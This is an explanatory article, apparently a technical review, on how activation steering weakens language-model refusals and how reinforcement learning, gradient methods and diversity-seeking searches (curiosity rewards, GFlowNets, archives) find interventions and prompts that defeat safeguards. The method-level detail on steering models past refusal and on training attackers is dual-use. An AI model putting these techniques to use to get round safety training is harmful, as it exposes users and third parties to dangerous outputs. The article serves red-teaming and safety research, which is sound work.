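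Xiong and colleagues attribute the weakened refusal to changes in the first few words of a reply. The steered and unsteered models' next-token probabilities differed most at the start. A reply that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal. If steering makes the model open with a bracket or a cheerful acceptance instead, the rest of the reply tends to follow from that opening. They also found that steering moved harmful requests towards the region of activation space that harmless ones occupy. In a two-dimensional plot of a late layer, about 60 percent of the harmful requests crossed to the harmless side, but such plots distort distances, so the exact share means little.

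Repeating the usual tests may not reveal the damage. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé III, 2026) compared five steering methods meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, using models of up to eight billion parameters. All five reduced these mistaken refusals, and the models largely kept their general abilities and went on refusing plainly harmful requests. But the steered models were substantially easier to jailbreak, even when the method was designed to preserve refusal of harmful requests.

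This result differs from that of Xiong and colleagues, whose steered models also failed on plain requests, so the damage must depend on the vector and how it is applied. *SteeringSafety*, a comparison across 17 datasets and three models, likewise found severe side effects in only some combinations of method, model and type of safety test. A good result for one vector is therefore weak evidence about another. Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers red-team the steered model before release, and again whenever the vector, its strength or the layer changes.

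### How much of the damage comes from the refusal direction?

An intervention might weaken refusal because its vector happens to point partly against the refusal direction. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found good evidence for this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They built vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness from contrasting answers to multiple-choice questions, and tested them on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait, steering raised compliance with harmful requests by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50. The large shifts occurred when the requests came with simple jailbreak wordings. Without those wordings, the change was typically under 15 points.

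For each vector, Li and colleagues measured the cosine with the refusal direction and the rate at which compliance changed as they increased the steering strength. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction tended to raise compliance, and vectors that pointed along it tended to lower it. Under one of the jailbreak wordings, the cosine accounted for at least 85 percent of the variation between vectors in five of the six models. It accounted for only 2 percent in the smallest, Qwen 2.5 3B. (The published statistics imply about nine vectors per model, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

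Li and colleagues tested whether the overlap caused the damage by removing it from the steering vectors. They used the projection formula given earlier, but applied it to the steering vector instead of the model's activations. In the five larger models, this shrank the average change in compliance by only about 15 to 25 percent, so most of the damage remained even though the cosine predicts it. Vectors that overlap with the hand-built refusal direction may also overlap with the other refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found, or later layers may recreate the removed part.

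Direct overlap explains even less in the experiments of Korznikov and colleagues. The 30 features that weakened refusal most had an average cosine of 0.027 with the refusal direction. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in size, which is 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. So these features were nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, much as random ones would be.

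The two findings are compatible because a vector built from contrasting behaviours can easily share a component with the refusal direction, while an arbitrary direction in thousands of dimensions almost never does. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that arbitrary vectors interfere with the non-linear processing that produces a refusal. The cosine similarities they report are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, since perpendicular directions can still interfere in later layers.

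### Removing the harmful part of a vector

Since removing the known refusal direction helps so little, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) uses an optimiser to find a better direction to remove, r, which has length one. The method subtracts the steering vector's component along r and rescales the result to the original length. For example, if the steering vector is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the subtraction gives (0, 4) and the rescaling gives (0, 5).

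The optimiser favours directions whose removal keeps words typical of refusal likely when the steered model answers a harmful request. It must also satisfy two constraints:

- The new vector should have nearly the same intended effect as the old one.
- The steered model should not refuse harmless requests more often than the unsteered model does.

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for three traits (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) on plain harmful requests and under six prompt attacks, three of which were not used in the optimisation. The table gives average compliance rates in percent.

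| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The corrected vectors kept most or all of their intended effect, from 88 percent on average for Qwen 14B to 113 percent for Llama. They raised refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous by at most about 4 points compared with the original vectors. But when Li and Kasneci dropped both constraints in a test on Llama, refusals of harmless requests rose by about 50 points.

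With the corrected vectors, compliance on the two Qwen models fell below the unsteered rate. Removing a harmful component should at best restore that rate, so the vectors must also strengthen refusal. The optimiser's objective allows this because it rewards refusal beyond the unsteered level.

The harmful directions for the three traits were similar but not identical. Removing their average from a vector for a fourth trait, sycophancy, cut the rise in compliance on Qwen 7B from 10.6 points to 4.7. A developer who wants the full benefit would therefore have to run the optimisation for each new vector, which takes one or two hours on a single graphics processor. The method protects against accidents by developers but not against people who hold the weights and want harmful answers, since they can use an uncorrected vector.

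### Random search as the baseline

If random directions sometimes work, a search that finds a successful intervention has not shown that it learned anything. Suppose each random direction has a probability p of making the model answer a given request. The probability of at least one success in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 10 percent and n = 20, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. A program that draws directions at random and stops at the first success would therefore look like a capable red-teaming tool. With p = 4.6 percent, Llama's average in the experiments of Korznikov and colleagues, the chance over 20 tries is 61 percent. With p = 0.1 percent, the rate for Llama's most resistant categories, it is only 2 percent.

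The share of requests that succeed at least once in 20 random tries depends on how success rates vary across requests, not only on their average. If every request has a 10 percent success rate per try, 20 tries succeed on about 88 percent of requests. If half the requests have a 20 percent rate and the other half have a rate of zero, the average is still 10 percent, but 20 tries succeed on about 99 percent of the first half and none of the second, or 49 percent overall. A fair baseline therefore needs random trials on each request, at the same strength and with the same judge as the learned search.

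The random-search baseline also needs the same budget as the learned search. A program that learns which features to choose may use thousands of training trials before it returns a single intervention. If it used 10,000, random search should get 10,000 too, which would yield about 460 successes at a 4.6 percent success rate. The learned search can still be useful on resistant requests. If random search succeeds on these only 0.1 percent of the time, it needs 1,000 trials on average for one success, so a program that regularly succeeds within 50 trials, including training, has found a pattern that random search misses.

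An intervention meant to work on many requests should be compared with the best random result rather than the average one. Korznikov and colleagues sampled 1,000 features, and the best worked on 35 requests, while the average feature worked on fewer than five. Picking the best of so many candidates favours lucky ones, so both the best random direction and the learned one need a second test on requests that were not used in the search.

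## How can reinforcement learning choose among thousands of features?

A program that tests features one at a time doesn't need to learn anything, but it cannot test every combination, even with a small dictionary. A dictionary of 16,384 features contains about 134 million pairs, and if a program chooses a feature at every token of a 32-token answer, the number of possible sequences is

16,384³² ≈ 10¹³⁵

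A program can try only a tiny fraction of these sequences, so it has to use the results of those it tries to infer which others are promising. Reinforcement learning does this with a policy, a rule (here a small neural network) that picks an action from the set of possible actions (the action space) based on the current state, and eventually receives a reward. Training makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely. When developers train a language model to refuse, the language model is the policy, but in an internal search the language model stays fixed and a separate policy chooses which of the model's features to amplify.

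### One reward for 32 choices

A judge normally scores a finished answer, so a policy that makes 32 choices receives a single reward for all of them. This is a sparse reward, and working out which choices led to it is the credit assignment problem.

Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1. The feature chosen at the third token may have caused the success, while the other 31 choices did nothing or some even made success less likely. A single answer doesn't show which choices helped, so the simplest algorithms make all 32 slightly more likely and average over many answers, with longer answers requiring more averaging. This works because a useful choice will turn up more often in successful answers than in failed ones, while an irrelevant choice will turn up about equally in both.

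A second network, the critic, makes the averaging more efficient by predicting the reward from the state. The advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction, so it measures how much better the answer did than expected. If the critic predicts 0.4 and the answer receives a reward of 1, the advantage is 0.6. If the critic predicts 0.95 because the request is easy, the advantage is only 0.05, so the chosen feature gets little credit when almost any feature would have succeeded.

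A critic doesn't help when successes are very rare. If every answer in a batch earns zero, the policy gets no information about which features came closest to working. Korznikov and colleagues measured a 4.6 percent success rate for random directions on Llama 3.1 8B. At that rate, about 31 percent of batches of eight answers would contain at least one success, compared with fewer than 1 percent at the 0.1 percent rate of the most resistant categories.

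### Methods for large action spaces

The numbering of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so a policy that treats them as 16,384 unrelated options learns nothing about one feature by trying a similar one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem by representing each action as a vector, called an embedding, so that similar actions lie close together. The policy outputs a point in that space, which usually doesn't match any real action. The program then finds the k real actions nearest to the point, uses the critic to estimate the value of each, and takes the one with the highest estimate.

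The direction of an SAE feature is a natural embedding for it. In the earlier toy dictionary, "legal language" had the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "French text" had (0, 0, 1). If the policy outputs (0.5, 0.9, 0.1), the legal feature is about 0.17 away and the French feature about 1.37 away, so the lookup returns the legal feature first.

A larger k gives better actions but makes choosing them slower. If the values of the nearby actions are spread evenly between one point below and one point above some average, the best of k actions falls short of the maximum by 2/(k + 1) on average, according to the formula that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues derive. The shortfall is 1 for a single neighbour, 0.2 for nine and 0.02 for 99, so the first nine neighbours give most of the benefit.

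They tested the method on tasks with up to a million actions. On a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, taking the single nearest action worked well even with a million options. On a recommendation task with 13,138 items, the agent failed to learn this way, apparently because some states required an item that was rarely useful elsewhere. Training was about 15 times slower when the critic scored every item than when it scored only the nearest 1 percent.

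Choosing features that weaken a safeguard is probably more like the recommendation task. Korznikov and colleagues found that a feature that worked on one request rarely worked on requests from other categories. The directions in a large dictionary may also be nearly perpendicular to one another, so even a feature's nearest neighbour might not be very similar to it. The method also needs some successes to learn from. On the larger recommendation tasks, exploring at random typically performed half as well as exploring among items already known to be good.

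A policy can also learn which actions to ignore. *Learn What Not to Learn* (Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues, 2018) uses Zork, a text adventure game in which the player can type more than a thousand commands at any point. Most are useless, and the game's reply often shows this immediately, for example by stating that there are no trees to climb. A second network learns to predict these replies from the current state, and the program removes an action only if its score for "useless" stays above a threshold after subtracting a margin of error. With a score of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.5, the program removes the action if the margin is 0.2, since the score could be as low as 0.6, but keeps it if the margin is 0.4, since the score could be as low as 0.4.

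Eliminating useless actions could save many trials, because an ordinary learner has to discover that each one is useless through its long-term effect on the reward. Zahavy and colleagues calculate that the number of wasted trials per action and state can grow as (1 − γ)⁻⁵, where γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to an immediate one. For γ = 0.99, this factor is ten billion.

Steering has no built-in equivalent of the game's replies, so a tester would have to supply a signal for which features to remove. Incoherent text is a plausible signal, since a feature that reliably turns answers into gibberish is not worth trying again. There is less reason to remove a feature that failed on one request, because it may succeed on the next.

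Another approach splits one large choice into several small ones. *Large-scale Interactive Recommendation with Tree-structured Policy Gradient* (2018) groups similar items into a balanced tree and trains a policy to pick a branch at each node. With two branches per node, the policy can reach any of 16,384 (2¹⁴) features in 14 choices. However, a wrong choice at the first node excludes half the features, including any that were grouped badly.

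An action may also have several parts, such as a feature, a strength and a layer. With 16,384 features, five strengths and 26 layers, there are about 2.1 million combinations. *Action Branching Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives each part its own set of outputs, so the network needs only 16,384 + 5 + 26 = 16,415 outputs. This saving is partly illusory for SAEs because each layer has its own dictionary. Feature 500 at one layer is unrelated to feature 500 at the next, so choosing the layer and the feature independently makes little sense. Choosing the layer first and then the feature given that layer would be better. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) implements such step-by-step choice, along with independent outputs and a single joint choice, in three families of reinforcement learning algorithms.

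Finally, a policy can output how much to turn each feature up or down, instead of picking features from a list. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) does this in robotics. Its policy observes the robot's situation and some of the controller's internal features, then adjusts those features while the controller itself stays fixed. The researchers keep the problem manageable by first selecting a small set of relevant features for each target behaviour. A red-teamer who doesn't know which features matter cannot easily make that selection, and the results of Korznikov and colleagues suggest that feature descriptions would be a poor guide.

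### Control Reinforcement Learning, step by step

Cho and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to feature choice in a language model, mainly Google's Gemma 2 2B, using a published dictionary of about 16,000 features for each layer. They define the problem as follows:

- The state is the activation at one layer for the current token.
- The action is the choice of one feature, whose direction the program adds to that activation at a fixed strength.
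- The transition is the rest of the model's computation, which produces the next token and so the next state.
- The reward arrives at the end. On HarmBench it is 1 if a classifier rules that the model refused the harmful request and 0 otherwise.

A red-teaming search would keep the first three parts and reward compliance instead of refusal.

The state is incomplete because the policy sees an activation at one layer but not the token that the model is about to produce, which affects everything that follows. Cho and colleagues accept this as an approximation, reasoning that an activation already carries much of what the model has read. They also have the model pick its most probable token at each step, so the same choices of features always give the same answer.

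The policy is a two-layer network that uses the activation to score each feature. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities, so three features scored 2, 1 and 0 would get about 67, 24 and 9 percent. During training, the program draws a feature at random according to these probabilities, so it sometimes tries lower-scoring features. During testing, it always picks the highest-scoring one. The critic is another network of the same size that predicts the reward from the same activation.

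After each batch of answers, an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates both networks. For every token, it computes the advantage

advantage = reward − critic's prediction

and makes the chosen feature more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. PPO also limits how much the policy gains from any one batch. Suppose the policy gave a feature a probability of 1 percent when it chose it, and the limit is a 20 percent change. Raising the probability to 1.2 percent improves PPO's objective, but raising it further brings no additional benefit until the next batch. Without such a limit, a few lucky answers could push the policy towards a feature that had little to do with their success.

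Each token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that token, so credit assignment remains crude. If the critic predicts 0.4 at the first token and 0.9 at the twentieth, and the final reward is 1, the first choice gets an advantage of 0.6 and the twentieth gets 0.1, regardless of which one mattered. Many reinforcement learning systems instead use the change in the prediction from one step to the next, which gives more credit to the choice just before a jump.

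Training for HarmBench took about three hours on one data-centre GPU. The reported batch size and number of updates imply at most about 8,000 answers, or 256,000 feature choices. If the policy had spread these choices evenly, it would have tried each feature about 16 times, usually at different tokens and on different requests. The policy has to generalise from similar states or concentrate on features that succeed early, because it gets very little evidence about each feature.

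The unsteered model already refused more than 40 percent of the harmful requests, so almost every batch contained both successes and failures. A red-teaming search might lack this advantage, because a policy rewarded for compliance would start with almost no successes on a model that nearly always refuses.

### How much did learning add?

The best evidence comes from comparing the learned policy with two rules that involve no learning. One picks a random feature at each token, and the other picks whichever feature is already most active. The table also includes BBQ, a test of social bias, limited here to questions that don't give enough information to answer them. The learned policy in the table could choose any feature in the dictionary, whereas the full system adds a masking rule that limits the choice.

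| Feature chosen at each token | Harmful requests refused, HarmBench (%) | Unbiased answers, BBQ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.46 | 60.17 |
| Random | 45.35 | 58.36 |
| Most active | 48.03 | 59.94 |
| Learned | 48.67 | 62.55 |

On HarmBench, the learned policy gained 7.21 points over no steering, and the most-active rule gained 6.57. The rule therefore achieved about nine tenths of the policy's improvement without learning, and random features achieved about half. Cho and colleagues write that the learned policy provides most of the gain, which is true only if the comparison leaves out the simple rules.

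The remaining difference of 0.64 points is too small to mean much. The learned policy's result had a standard deviation of 0.56 points over three runs, and the paper reports no spread for the most-active rule. The difference is probably only about two requests, since many of the paper's single-run percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 280, which suggests a test set of 280 requests.

The starting point is also uncertain. Without steering, the refusal rate varied with a standard deviation of 9.05 points over three runs, so the average of 41.46 could easily be off by five points. The same team elsewhere reports 46.61 percent for the unsteered model, and against that figure the learned policy gained only about 2 points. (The classifier that supplied the reward also scored the test, which may flatter the learned policy.)

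Learning did better on BBQ, where the policy raised the score by 2.38 points and both simple rules slightly lowered it. This is possibly because a BBQ answer is a single token, so each reward can be credited to exactly one choice. That is only a guess from two tasks, but it suggests that researchers should try learned feature choice on short decisions, such as the first few tokens of a reply, before using a policy to steer a whole answer.

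The method also had little effect on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 0.71 percent of the harmful requests without steering and 6.07 percent with it.

Changing several layers at once had a much larger effect. Policies at multiple layers of Gemma raised refusals on HarmBench to 87.14 percent, though Cho and colleagues report no spread for this figure. A variant that shares one policy across all layers uses fewer resources and reached 71.43 percent in a single run.

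Adding features at every layer makes it hard to tell which one changed the answer. With one layer, the log for a 32-token answer lists 32 features, and a researcher can remove each in turn to see whether the answer changes. With all 26 layers, the log would list 832 features, and a feature added at an early layer would affect which features the policy picks later. Red-teamers who only want to know whether a safeguard can fail may accept this, but those who want to repair it need to know what made it fail, so the stronger result may be less useful to them.

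The large effect of intervening at several layers doesn't depend on reinforcement learning either. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) lets the model answer a set of requests, records how active each feature is as the model writes, and calculates the correlation between each feature's activation and success. It then amplifies the most strongly correlated feature at every layer, at a strength equal to that feature's average activation in successful answers. The features stay the same for every token and every request, and the method needs no policy or critic.

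Amplifying fixed features at several layers raised refusals on HarmBench from 46.61 to 73.75 percent, with a standard deviation of 8.84 points over five runs. Amplifying only the best feature left the rate at 46.61 percent. The fixed features matched the shared-policy variant of Control Reinforcement Learning, so the number of layers seems to matter far more than whether a policy picks the features. The version with multiple policies scored 13 points higher than the fixed features. Some of that gain may be a real benefit of learning, but it is hard to tell because that version's spread isn't reported.

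Cho and colleagues also tested a difference-of-means vector, after adapting it to the tokens the model generates. It averaged 43.14 percent, with a standard deviation of 28.95 points. This result is surprising given how reliably Arditi and colleagues induced refusal with such vectors, and it may be due more to the adaptation than to the approach.

### Adjusting many features at once

Choosing one feature per token keeps the log readable, but a behaviour may depend on many features together. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) trains an adapter, a single-layer network that reads an activation and outputs an adjustment for every feature in the dictionary. Each feature has a threshold. Adjustments smaller in size than the threshold become zero, and larger ones shrink by that amount. With a threshold of 0.5, a proposed change of 0.8 becomes 0.3, −0.9 becomes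 −0.4, and 0.2 becomes zero. Unlike the policy in Control Reinforcement Learning, the adapter can suppress features as well as amplify them.

On average, the adapter adjusted about 95 features on Gemma 2 2B and about 58 on the 9B version. Its training calculates how a small change in each adjustment would affect the objective, so it doesn't have to search through the enormous number of possible combinations.

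Despite its name, Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning trains on pairs of answers, one better than the other, rather than on a reward at the end of an answer. Training raises the average log-probability per token that the steered model gives to the better answer, relative to the worse one, until the gap exceeds a set margin. Because both answers already exist, the model generates no text during training, and the gradient passes directly from the objective to the adapter.

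On the 9B model, the adapter reduced the loss for this objective from 6.09 to 2.46, slightly better than the 2.74 achieved by training all the model's weights. But the model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 75.73 percent to zero with the adapter, while the fully trained model scored 77.78 percent. On the 2B model, accuracy fell from 53.45 percent to 7.05 percent with the adapter and 4.40 percent with full training. A search that adjusts dozens of features can evidently damage a model badly in ways its objective doesn't measure, so a red-teaming version would need a separate check that the model still works.

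Because the adapter changed so many features at once, Ferrao and colleagues tested them in groups. They used an automated classifier to sort the features by description, then switched off the adapter's adjustments to one group at a time. On the 2B model, switching off the adjustments to style and formatting features raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while doing the same for features related to subjects such as honesty and safety raised it only to 2.63. The adapter had met the preference objective largely by changing how answers look. Tests like this can partly explain the adapter's behavior when the log of individual changes is unreadable, although they depend on the feature descriptions being right.

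### Search by AI agents

An AI agent can search a dictionary more like a researcher, by forming a guess, testing it and revising it. In the benchmark of Tan and colleagues, each agent wrote short texts, looked up which of 131,072 features they activated, and compared the candidates on further texts. In one investigation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 looked for a feature for cats. It found one that responded strongly to sentences about cats, then tested it on phrases such as "catalytic converter" and "copycat killer". The feature responded to those too, so the agent concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat" and rejected it.

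This reasoning saves many trials. On average, the agents directly tested between 14 and 80 features per investigation, at most about 0.06 percent of the dictionary. Testing more features didn't reliably help. Kimi K3, which had the highest overall score, tested 32, while Claude Opus 5 tested 80 and came second. The agents sometimes misread their evidence. When searching for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 submitted one that was more active on its English control text than on the Portuguese text.

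The features the agents chose were much worse at steering than at recognising a concept, probably partly because of the benchmark's design. While searching, the agents could measure only how active a feature was on a text. They could not amplify the feature and read the result. The benchmark did that only after they had submitted their choice. An agent that could steer during the search might do considerably better.

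Agents in this benchmark also received a named concept to look for, but nobody can name the concept behind an unknown safeguard failure in advance. An agent that starts from feature descriptions would have little reason to try a feature such as "brand identity", which weakened refusal in experiments by Korznikov and colleagues. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this bias, because its policy learns only from rewards, not from descriptions. It needs thousands of answers to learn what an agent might guess at once, but it can find features that an agent would not think to try.

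### When is reinforcement learning needed?

Someone who can steer a model's activations usually also has its weights, and can therefore calculate gradients. One gradient calculation is enough to estimate how amplifying each feature would change the score. Suppose the gradient of the score with respect to the activation is (1, 2, −1). Amplifying "legal language", with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), should then raise the score at a rate of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, while amplifying "French text", with direction (0, 0, 1), should lower it at a rate of 1. These estimates hold only for small changes, but reinforcement learning would need many answers from the model to get the same information.

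In a similar example from robotics, *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026) trains a network to steer a fixed robot controller. The controller is differentiable, so the steering network learns directly from gradients passed through it, which makes its updates less noisy.

In a language model, the gradient breaks at two points. At each step, the model converts its scores into a single token, and a small change in an activation either leaves that token the same or switches it to another. The judge then reads the finished text, and it may be a separate model whose internals the tester cannot access. Researchers avoid both problems by scoring the probability of answers written in advance, as Ferrao and colleagues did with paired answers and Wollschläger and colleagues did when optimising refusal directions. Because this kind of search looks for ways to produce the given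 answers, it may miss an intervention that makes the model fail in words nobody anticipated.

Reinforcement learning needs only the judge's score for whatever the model writes, so it suits cases where the failure can take many forms and the best feature depends on what the model has already written. If the intervention is a single fixed feature, there is no sequence of choices to learn, and testing every candidate directly is simpler. If the tester has good example answers and wants one direction that works on many requests, gradient descent probably needs less compute and is more reliable. Reinforcement learning is most justified for interventions that change from token to token, but the HarmBench result so far gives little support for using it there.

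No published study seems to have trained such a policy with a red-teaming reward (one for making a safeguard fail). A limited search of preprints from October 2025 onwards found none, but it could have missed some. Joad and colleagues' results with 11 directions suggest that inducing refusal is easier than defeating it, so Cho and colleagues' experiments are weak evidence about how a red-teaming policy would perform. A policy rewarded for compliance might find few interventions that work, or it might quickly find the known refusal direction and stop there.

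## Why does a search keep finding the same failure, and what makes it find others?

A search that only maximises reward has no reason to look for a second failure once it has found a good one. Suppose a policy can choose among three interventions, A, B and C, to which the judge gives average scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. If the policy chooses them with probabilities a, b and c, its expected reward is

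0.9a + 0.8b + 0.3c

Moving probability from B to A always raises this sum, so the maximum is at a = 1. B may exploit a different weakness that the developer needs to know about, but under this objective choosing B always scores 0.1 less than choosing A. This leads to mode collapse, in which a search settles on one or a few successful solutions and stops finding others.

A search can collapse onto one intervention even when another scores equally well. Any mix of the two earns the same reward, but training raises the probability of whichever happens to succeed first, so the search tries that one more often and it succeeds more often.

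Most of the evidence comes from prompt search with trained attacker models. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained one attacker against Google's Gemma 2B with no incentive for variety. A judge rated the responses to 98.45 percent of its prompts as toxic, but the prompts were almost identical. The same prompts worked 90.81 percent of the time on one of ten other models and never on the other nine. The high success rate on Gemma therefore reflected essentially one weakness.

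### Rewarding randomness

The simplest remedy is an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

H = −(a log a + b log b + c log c)

It is zero if the policy always makes the same choice and highest if all choices are equally likely. With a bonus of weight T, the objective becomes

maximise expected score + T × H

and the best policy chooses each intervention with probability proportional to exp(score/T). The table shows the result for the three interventions.

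| Weight T | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 88 | 12 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 47 | 39 | 14 | 0.78 |

With a small entropy bonus, the policy chooses B again and its average score barely drops. With a large one, it chooses C, which scores poorly, one time in seven. But entropy ignores how similar the choices are. If a dictionary contained 100 near-copies of A, a policy could get a large bonus by spreading its choices over the copies.

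In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) found that an entropy bonus alone made an attacker's prompts slightly more varied in meaning but not in wording. Sampling the attacker's words more randomly helped somewhat, but much less than rewarding novelty directly.

### Rewarding novelty

A novelty reward compares each attempt with earlier ones:

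maximise score + λ × novelty

Hong and colleagues measured a prompt's novelty by how few phrases it shares with earlier prompts and by how far its meaning is from theirs. They added an entropy bonus and a penalty for straying too far from ordinary language. A solution becomes less novel each time the policy repeats it, so the policy eventually has to try something else.

The weight λ on novelty strongly affects what the search tries next. Suppose the search has tried A many times and B a little, so their novelty is 0.1 and 0.6, while C is untried and has a novelty of 1. With λ = 0.1, the totals for A, B and C are 0.91, 0.86 and 0.40, and the search keeps choosing A. With λ = 0.5, they are 0.95, 1.10 and 0.80, and it moves on to B. With λ = 2, they are 1.1, 2.0 and 2.3, and it chooses C, mostly because C is new. Hong and colleagues say that the weight needs tuning and may depend on the model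 and the task.

On two models trained to follow instructions, their method found more prompts that succeeded, and more varied ones, than reward alone did. The attacker, which had only 137 million parameters, also found 196 prompts that drew responses rated toxic from Llama 2 7B, which had given no toxic responses on a standard test.

Some of those 196 may be mistakes by the judge. One printed example is a reply that college football is not a real activity, which the classifier rated 51 percent likely to be toxic. A search for novelty probably finds such mistakes more often, because it favours unusual text. When Lee and colleagues ran the novelty method against the same Llama model with a different classifier, it found no successful prompts. *DiveR-CT* (2024) raises the further problem that rewards for differing in meaning from past prompts encourage diversity at first but work less well as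 training continues.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) aim to choose each solution with a probability proportional to its reward:

p(x) = R(x) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible solutions. If the rewards are the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, then Z = 2 and the target probabilities are 45, 40 and 15 percent. Training reduces the squared error

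(log(Z × p(x) / R(x)))²

If the policy chooses A 70 percent of the time, the error is (log(2 × 0.7 / 0.9))², or about 0.2. The error is zero at 45 percent, so training moves probability away from A even though A has the highest reward. In a real search, the sum Z has too many terms to calculate, so the program estimates it during training.

Lee and colleagues note that, for text, training a GFlowNet is mathematically equivalent to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. In practice, the training differs because a GFlowNet can learn repeatedly from stored attempts, including ones it sampled with extra randomness, which should help when successes are rare.

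The first stage was not enough on models with strong safeguards, so Lee and colleagues added a second. They collected the successful prompts from the first stage and trained a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate all of them equally. The table shows the percentage of prompts that drew a toxic response for attackers trained against Gemma 2B, including on three models they had not trained against.

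| Training method | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, no diversity incentive | 98.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 90.81 |
| Reward plus novelty | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GFlowNet | 11.57 | 5.15 | 13.21 | 43.64 |
| GFlowNet, then imitation | 85.16 | 27.39 | 52.01 | 66.63 |

The two-stage attacker succeeded somewhat less often on Gemma but far more often on most other models. The imitation stage took under 5 percent of the training time. An internal search could easily copy this stage by storing every intervention that worked and training a new policy on all of them.

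GFlowNets are sensitive to how strongly the reward favours high scores. Raising the three example rewards to the tenth power changes the target probabilities from 45, 40 and 15 percent to about 76, 24 and 0 percent. Depending on the exponent, the first stage alone lost much of either its diversity or its success, while the two-stage version was robust to the choice of exponent.

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, describe GFlowNets as notoriously unstable and prone to mode collapse themselves, especially with the noisy rewards typical of red-teaming. They compare solutions in pairs so that they don't have to estimate the normalizing constant Z. The goal is for p(A)/p(B) to equal R(A)/R(B), which is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 in the example, and Z cancels out of the ratio. They also filter noisy rewards and add a term that discourages gibberish.

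*DiveR-CT* objects that sampling in proportion to reward gives the policy no incentive to look for new kinds of solution. The policy has to find a failure before it can sample it in proportion to its reward. Finding it may be the harder problem in an internal search on a resistant category of requests, where Korznikov and colleagues saw random directions succeed about once in 1,000 tries.

### Archives and lists of goals

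An archive prevents a strong solution from displacing a different, weaker one. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan et al., 2024) sorts its archive of prompts into a grid by risk category and attack style. Each cell keeps its best prompt, so the search tries to maximise the sum of the best scores over all cells. The program repeatedly takes a prompt from the archive, adapts it to another cell and stores the new version there if it beats that cell's current prompt (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025). A prompt that works for one category can often be adapted to another with small changes.

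The grid determines which prompts count as different. If two prompts fall into separate cells, the archive keeps both. If they share a cell, it keeps one and discards the other, even if it then fills another cell with a third. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that someone must fix the categories in advance, that the size of the grid limits the number of prompts, and that the method needs a lot of computation. *RainbowPlus* (2025) relaxes the limit on the number of prompts by letting a cell hold every prompt that passes a quality threshold, so the archive could keep both prompts in a shared cell.

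In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel and colleagues (2024) first generate a varied list of goals, each with its own rule for checking success. One harmless example is to make an AI persuade a user to exercise daily. They then train an attacker on all the goals. It makes several attempts at each goal and is rewarded for attacks that both succeed and differ from its earlier attempts. The researchers report effective attacks that are considerably more varied than those from previous methods, though the variety of goals still depends on the list.

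Grids and goal lists may be less useful for internal search. Prompts about fraud and weapons have to differ, but the same vector can weaken refusal of both. Removing the refusal direction could fill every cell of a grid sorted by subject, so the archive would look diverse but contain only one intervention. Rewarding differences between attempts would still help if the search compares interventions or their effects rather than requests.

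### Adaptive Feature Masking

Cho and colleagues added a diversity mechanism to Control Reinforcement Learning, their system that amplifies one SAE feature per token. Adaptive Feature Masking limits the features that the policy may choose. For each answer, the policy starts with a small set, such as features that are often active. After each token, the program adds all the features that were active at that token:

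allowed next = allowed now + active now

For example, if the policy can choose among features 1 and 2, and the token activates features 2, 5 and 9, the policy can choose among 1, 2, 5 and 9 at the next token.

Cho and colleagues intend this to stop the policy from collapsing onto features it selected early. The mask does give the policy different choices for different texts, but it never removes a feature, so the policy could still choose feature 1 at all 32 tokens of an answer.

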